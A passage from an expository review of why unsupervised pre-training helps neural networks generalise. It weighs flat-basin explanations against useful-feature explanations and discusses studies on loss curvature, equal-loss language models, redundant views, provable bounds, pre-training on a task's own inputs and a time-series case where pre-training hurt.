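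In their model, this is also the flattest minimum if and only if the label noise is equally strong in all output directions. One example is a two-layer network that has to copy two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 to its two outputs. If the noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, the formula gives a total curvature of 18.7, compared with 8 at the flattest minimum. Xu and colleagues also found that uneven noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they switched a linear network to full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, the sharpening stopped.

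In this model, the final sharpness depends on the data and not on the starting weights, as long as training reaches a global minimum. Even if pre-training provided a flat starting point, it would then have no lasting effect on flatness. The result holds only for small learning rates. It also doesn't cover how long training takes to reach the minimum, so a short fine-tuning run could still keep some of its initial flatness.

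*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked curvature while training language models with 93 and 170 million weights. The largest curvatures were very high after the first update and then fell quickly. Later, batch size mattered most. After the same number of updates, small batches had led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones with lower loss.

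They explain the later phase with a formula for the long-run probability of being in basin i:

P(basin i) ∝ exp(−Lᵢ/τ)/√(det Hᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss at the bottom of the basin, det Hᵢ is the product of the curvatures there, and τ is a noise level proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A has a loss 0.01 lower than basin B, but a product of curvatures 100 times as large. The weights are in the flatter basin B 79% of the time if τ = 0.01, but almost always in A if τ = 0.001.

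The formula assumes that training runs long enough for networks to move freely between basins, so the starting point doesn't affect where they end up. The basin account depends on networks staying in the basins where they start, but if noise sorts them into flat basins, it does so by letting them leave.

### Equal pre-training loss, unequal results

The best evidence that flatness matters for pre-training comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which compares language models that predict masked words equally well but perform differently on later tasks.

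To make the pre-training losses truly equal, they used artificial text whose exact word probabilities they could compute. Some of it came from a random grammar, some from a chain of hidden states, and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 frequent tokens. A model that gives the true probabilities has the lowest possible loss, for example 3.196 on the grammar text. The text was unlimited, so the models could not overfit it.

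Near this limit, three things still changed the results on later tasks:

- Models that continued pre-training after the loss had stopped falling did better.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.
- Models did worse if they trained with an extra objective meant to damage later performance while keeping the pre-training loss the same.

The pattern also held when Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features. They also built a look-up table whose features were the true word probabilities. A linear classifier did worse on these than on the trained models' features, so perfect word prediction did not explain why the models' features were useful.

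Liu and colleagues found that among models with the same pre-training loss, flatter ones did better on the later tasks. They measured flatness by the sum of the loss's curvatures. They also proved, for a simple language of matched brackets, that the flattest of the models with equally low loss learns the most useful features.

Dinh and colleagues' argument is weaker here than it seems. Two sets of weights that compute the same function generalise equally well if training stops, but they can behave differently if it continues on a new task. If the target in the two-weight example changes from 1 to 2, gradient descent with small steps takes (1, 1) to (1.41, 1.41), changing the first weight by 41%. It takes (10, 0.1) to about (10.0015, 0.2), changing the first weight by only 0.015%. Flatness could therefore matter for a starting point even if it is irrelevant to a finished network.

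However, the evidence is a correlation, and the features could explain it, because longer training, greater size and a damaging objective all change the features as well as the flatness. In the bracket theorem, too, flatness helps only because the flattest model has the best features. The evidence also concerns the flatness of the pre-training loss, whereas the basin account needs good minima of the labelled loss, which is a different surface.

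Liu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent is biased towards flatter minima in language models. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who suggest that the uneven noise of natural text, where some words are much easier to predict than others, should make solutions sharper. The choice of loss can reconcile the two accounts. Xu and colleagues' exact results use squared error. With cross-entropy loss, the average squared gradient equals the sum of the curvatures once a model predicts the true probabilities, so minimising gradient fluctuations is the same as minimising sharpness. Real language models do not reach that point, so it is unclear which account describes them better.

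### Features that predict the label

The other explanation is that pre-training finds features that describe the inputs, and some of these features also predict the label. This explanation does not involve the shape of the region. Like the basin account, it requires the distribution of the inputs, P(X), to carry information about P(Y|X).

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* calls inputs that fail this requirement "uncooperative". For example, if x follows a normal distribution and y is the sine of x plus noise, the distribution of x is the same whatever function produces y, so pre-training should not help. Bengio and colleagues thought such cases could be much more common in regression than in classification tasks like digit recognition, where the classes are well separated.

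Their remedy uses labels during pre-training. While the first layer learns to model its input, a temporary output layer is trained to predict the label from that layer's output, and each update sums the gradients of the two objectives. Doing this for the first layer was enough, apparently because the layers above tend to keep the label information it captures.

The cotton futures and abalone tasks test both the premise and the remedy. The training errors on cotton futures are also used as evidence for the optimisation account. The table gives test errors for networks with two hidden layers. "Binary" and "real-valued" describe the input units of the RBM that pre-trained the first layer.

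| Pre-training | Cotton, misclassified | Abalone, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 4.2 |
| Binary | 45.0% | 4.47 |
| Binary, with labels in the first layer | 43.7% | 4.28 |
| Real-valued | 35.8% | 4.19 |
| Real-valued, with labels in the first layer | 31.4% | 4.18 |

The binary model described averaged financial returns poorly, and the network pre-trained with it had an error of 45.0%, the same as logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. With the same inputs and labels, pre-training with the real-valued model lowered the error by 7.2 points compared with no pre-training. Whether learning P(X) helps therefore depends on how well the pre-training method models it, as well as on the task.

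With 1,000 test examples, each cotton error is uncertain by about 1.5 points. The harm from the binary model could be due to chance, but the benefit of the real-valued one is too large to be. The further 4.4-point gain from labels is probably real too, and suggests that modelling the inputs alone missed features that matter for the price.

On the abalone dataset, good pre-training did no better than a random start, and poor pre-training did worse. This is hard to explain if pre-training helps only by giving the weights a suitable scale.

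The cotton result is clearer evidence that pre-training learns useful features than that it finds better minima. Pre-training with the real-valued model lowered training error by 9.5 points, more than it lowered test error. Good features made the training set easier to fit, but the result doesn't show that they also improved generalisation at the same training loss.

### More than one way to read off the label

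Useful features could also improve generalisation by being redundant. In *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*, Pinchaud (2012) suggests that images usually contain several indications of their label. For example, half a face may be enough to recognise a person. A "view" is a subset of features, and different views can carry separate evidence about the label.

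Combining several views can make classification more accurate. If three features each indicate the right class 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Once the first feature fits the training set, training only on labels does not reward the network for keeping the other two.

Pinchaud tested this on MNIST, with each digit labelled only as odd or even. The measure estimates how much information randomly chosen groups of hidden units carry about the label, and hence how many separate groups of a given quality the layer contains. Stacked RBMs preserved many views, while an RBM trained to predict the label apparently learned only one. A second supervised model, designed to learn several views, learned highly redundant ones.

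This fits the poor results of greedy pre-training with labels, which Bengio and colleagues blamed on lost information. Pinchaud also found useful, non-redundant features in wide layers but not in narrow ones, which is consistent with pre-training harming narrow digit networks. Each further RBM layer made the features more nearly independent within each class, which makes the classes easier to separate, but also left fewer views. That trade-off might explain why performance fell again in the deepest pre-trained networks.

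Pinchaud measured the features before fine-tuning and did not report classification errors. The study therefore shows that unsupervised features keep more information about the label, but it does not show that this information remains after fine-tuning or causes the lower test error.

### When theory guarantees an advantage

*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023), by Ge and colleagues, turns the premise about P(X) into a condition. Roughly, a model that fits the distribution of the unlabelled data well must also have nearly the right hidden features, up to harmless changes such as a rotation. Some condition like this is necessary. For example, suppose the hidden features are z = Ax, where the inputs x are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so no amount of unlabelled data gives any information about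 A.

Under the condition, the guaranteed error has two parts. One shrinks with the number m of unlabelled examples and the other with the number n of labelled ones. Leaving out constants, the bound is

√(C₁/m) + √(C₂/n)

where C₁ measures how complicated the features can be and C₂ how complicated the final predictor can be. Learning everything from labels gives roughly √((C₁ + C₂)/n) if the complexities add up. With C₁ = 10,000, C₂ = 100 and 10,000 labelled examples, a million unlabelled examples lower the bound from about 1.0 to 0.2.

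If the unlabelled examples also number 10,000, the bound with pre-training is 1.1, and the guaranteed advantage disappears. The theorem covers factor models, mixtures of normal distributions and some contrastive methods, but it explains only an advantage that comes from extra data, so it doesn't explain the original MNIST result, where both phases used the same images. It also concerns the number of examples needed, not where gradient descent starts or ends.

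Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result about where training starts. They study cases where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up better than its teacher. Their strong model is a single unit that computes f(w′x), with weights w of length 1, and the true label is f(v*′x). The inputs are normally distributed, with extra variance λ along one direction v. Pre-training estimates v from unlabelled inputs by principal component analysis and uses the estimate as the starting value of w.

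The function f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so the labels provide almost no guidance when training starts from a direction nearly unrelated to v*. With 10,000 inputs, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with v*, or an angle of 89.4°. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem showing that one pass through the data from such a start makes almost no progress, even with correct labels.

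In a region around v*, the slope of the loss leads back towards v*, apart from a limited error due to the weak labels. If pre-training starts the unit inside this region, training keeps it there with high probability and moves it closer to the target. This is a rigorous version of the claim that pre-training selects a basin and gradient descent stays in it.

The proof has four main assumptions: the extra variance is large enough to detect, v lies close to v*, the weak labels are good enough, and the learning rate is small enough. The second assumption is the premise about P(X) again, and it is related to the alignment condition for linear networks. It is also demanding, because for three common types of unit the region guaranteed by the proof extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from v*, although in simulations it reached about 50°.

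In this model, a randomly initialised network makes no progress and keeps a high training loss, rather than settling in a basin of poor solutions. The theorem therefore describes help with optimisation. It also assumes that the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it does not cover training with far more examples. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that principal component analysis may miss much of how large nonlinear networks learn features.

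They also tested 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using labels from smaller models as teachers. The earliest versions didn't surpass their teachers, but later ones did. How well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from a model's features predicted success better than the pre-training loss did, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But the tests froze the network and trained only a linear output layer, so they support the explanation based on useful features but don't test whether the weights stay in a basin.

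### Pre-training on the task's own inputs

Most modern pre-training uses new data, which makes it hard to tell whether a network generalises better because of its starting point or because of what it learned from the extra data. Pre-training on the task's own inputs removes this difficulty. The original MNIST experiments did this, as did Coser and colleagues with small transformers, and three other studies have tried it with larger networks or harder tasks.

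In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pre-trained image networks to fill in hidden patches, using only images from the target dataset. The results were competitive with ImageNet pre-training on several classification tasks. On COCO, pre-training on COCO's own images gave better object detection than supervised ImageNet pre-training in a comparable set-up. However, He and colleagues had found that networks trained from random weights can match ImageNet pre-training on COCO if they train for long enough, which makes the COCO result less impressive than it sounds.

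Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, did the same for text. They pre-trained ELECTRA and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, on the training texts of each of ten classification tasks. This gave better results than standard pre-training on books and Wikipedia on seven of the ten tasks with ELECTRA and on five with RoBERTa, although the standard pre-training used about 10 to 500 times as much data. On these tasks, much of the benefit that people credit to general knowledge from a huge corpus seems to come from the pre-training objective.

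In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested transformers on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long input sequences. Transformers trained from random weights do much worse on these tasks than S4, a network built for long sequences. After pre-training on each task's own inputs, ordinary transformers matched S4's published performance. The gap that researchers had attributed to architecture was largely due to how well each network learned from labels alone.

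These results rule out extra examples as the whole explanation. The gains could still come from information in the inputs that the labels lack. A class label may carry only a few bits per example, while reconstructing an image or a sentence requires the network to learn about every part of it. The gains could also come from additional computation, or from easier optimisation of the kind that Coser and colleagues found in attention layers. Without a comparison of training losses, or of where the weights end up, the results do not favour a better basin over these alternatives.

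### A pre-trained start that did worse

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape*, report a case where pre-training did not lead to a good region. They fine-tuned Timer, a transformer pre-trained on large collections of time series, to forecast eight datasets, including exchange rates, weather and electricity use. The table gives the squared forecast error on four of these datasets after fine-tuning on a quarter of the training data and on all of it.

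| Data set | Fine-tuned, 25% | From scratch, 25% | Fine-tuned, 100% | From scratch, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.0865 | 0.1441 | 0.0910 | 0.0981 |
| ETTh2 (transformer sensors) | 0.2866 | 0.2891 | 0.3047 | 0.2777 |
| Weather | 0.1472 | 0.1627 | 0.1612 | 0.1526 |
| Electricity | 0.1344 | 0.1365 | 0.1344 | 0.1324 |

With a quarter of the data, the pre-trained model did better on all eight sets. With all the data, it did worse than training from scratch on six. Pre-training made the network overfit, giving it the lowest training loss but a higher test loss than the model trained from scratch. Erhan and colleagues found the reverse pattern of losses on MNIST.

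Zhang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss surface. In their plots, the surface has steep bumps around the pre-trained weights but is smooth around random weights. Hao and colleagues had seen the opposite with BERT. The smooth surface in Zhang's plots also has a much higher minimum loss, so smoothness alone is not evidence of a good region.

To remedy this, they mix the pre-trained weights with a smaller share of random ones before fine-tuning. In the main comparison, this gave the lowest error on all eight datasets at every fraction of the data. They argue that the mixture has lower curvature because its curvature is a weighted average of the curvatures at the pre-trained and random weights. They derive this by treating the loss as quadratic along the path between the two, but a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so under that assumption one end can't be sharp and the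 other flat.

The remedy closely resembles that of Ash and Adams, who shrank the weights of a trained network and added noise. A mixture with 85% pre-trained weights also shrinks those weights by 15%. Such mixtures often improved forecasts before any fine-tuning, so easier descent can't explain that improvement. On ETTh1, another set of sensor readings, Timer's error fell from 0.454 to 0.399. The pre-trained weights may have produced forecasts that were too extreme for the new data.

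The fine-tuned model's own error rose on seven of the eight sets with four times as much data, and stayed the same on the eighth. More data usually means more updates per pass, so a slightly too high learning rate could have done more harm. But if the region determined how well the network generalised, as the basin account holds, pre-training should not have gone from helping to hurting on six of the eight sets as labelled data increased.
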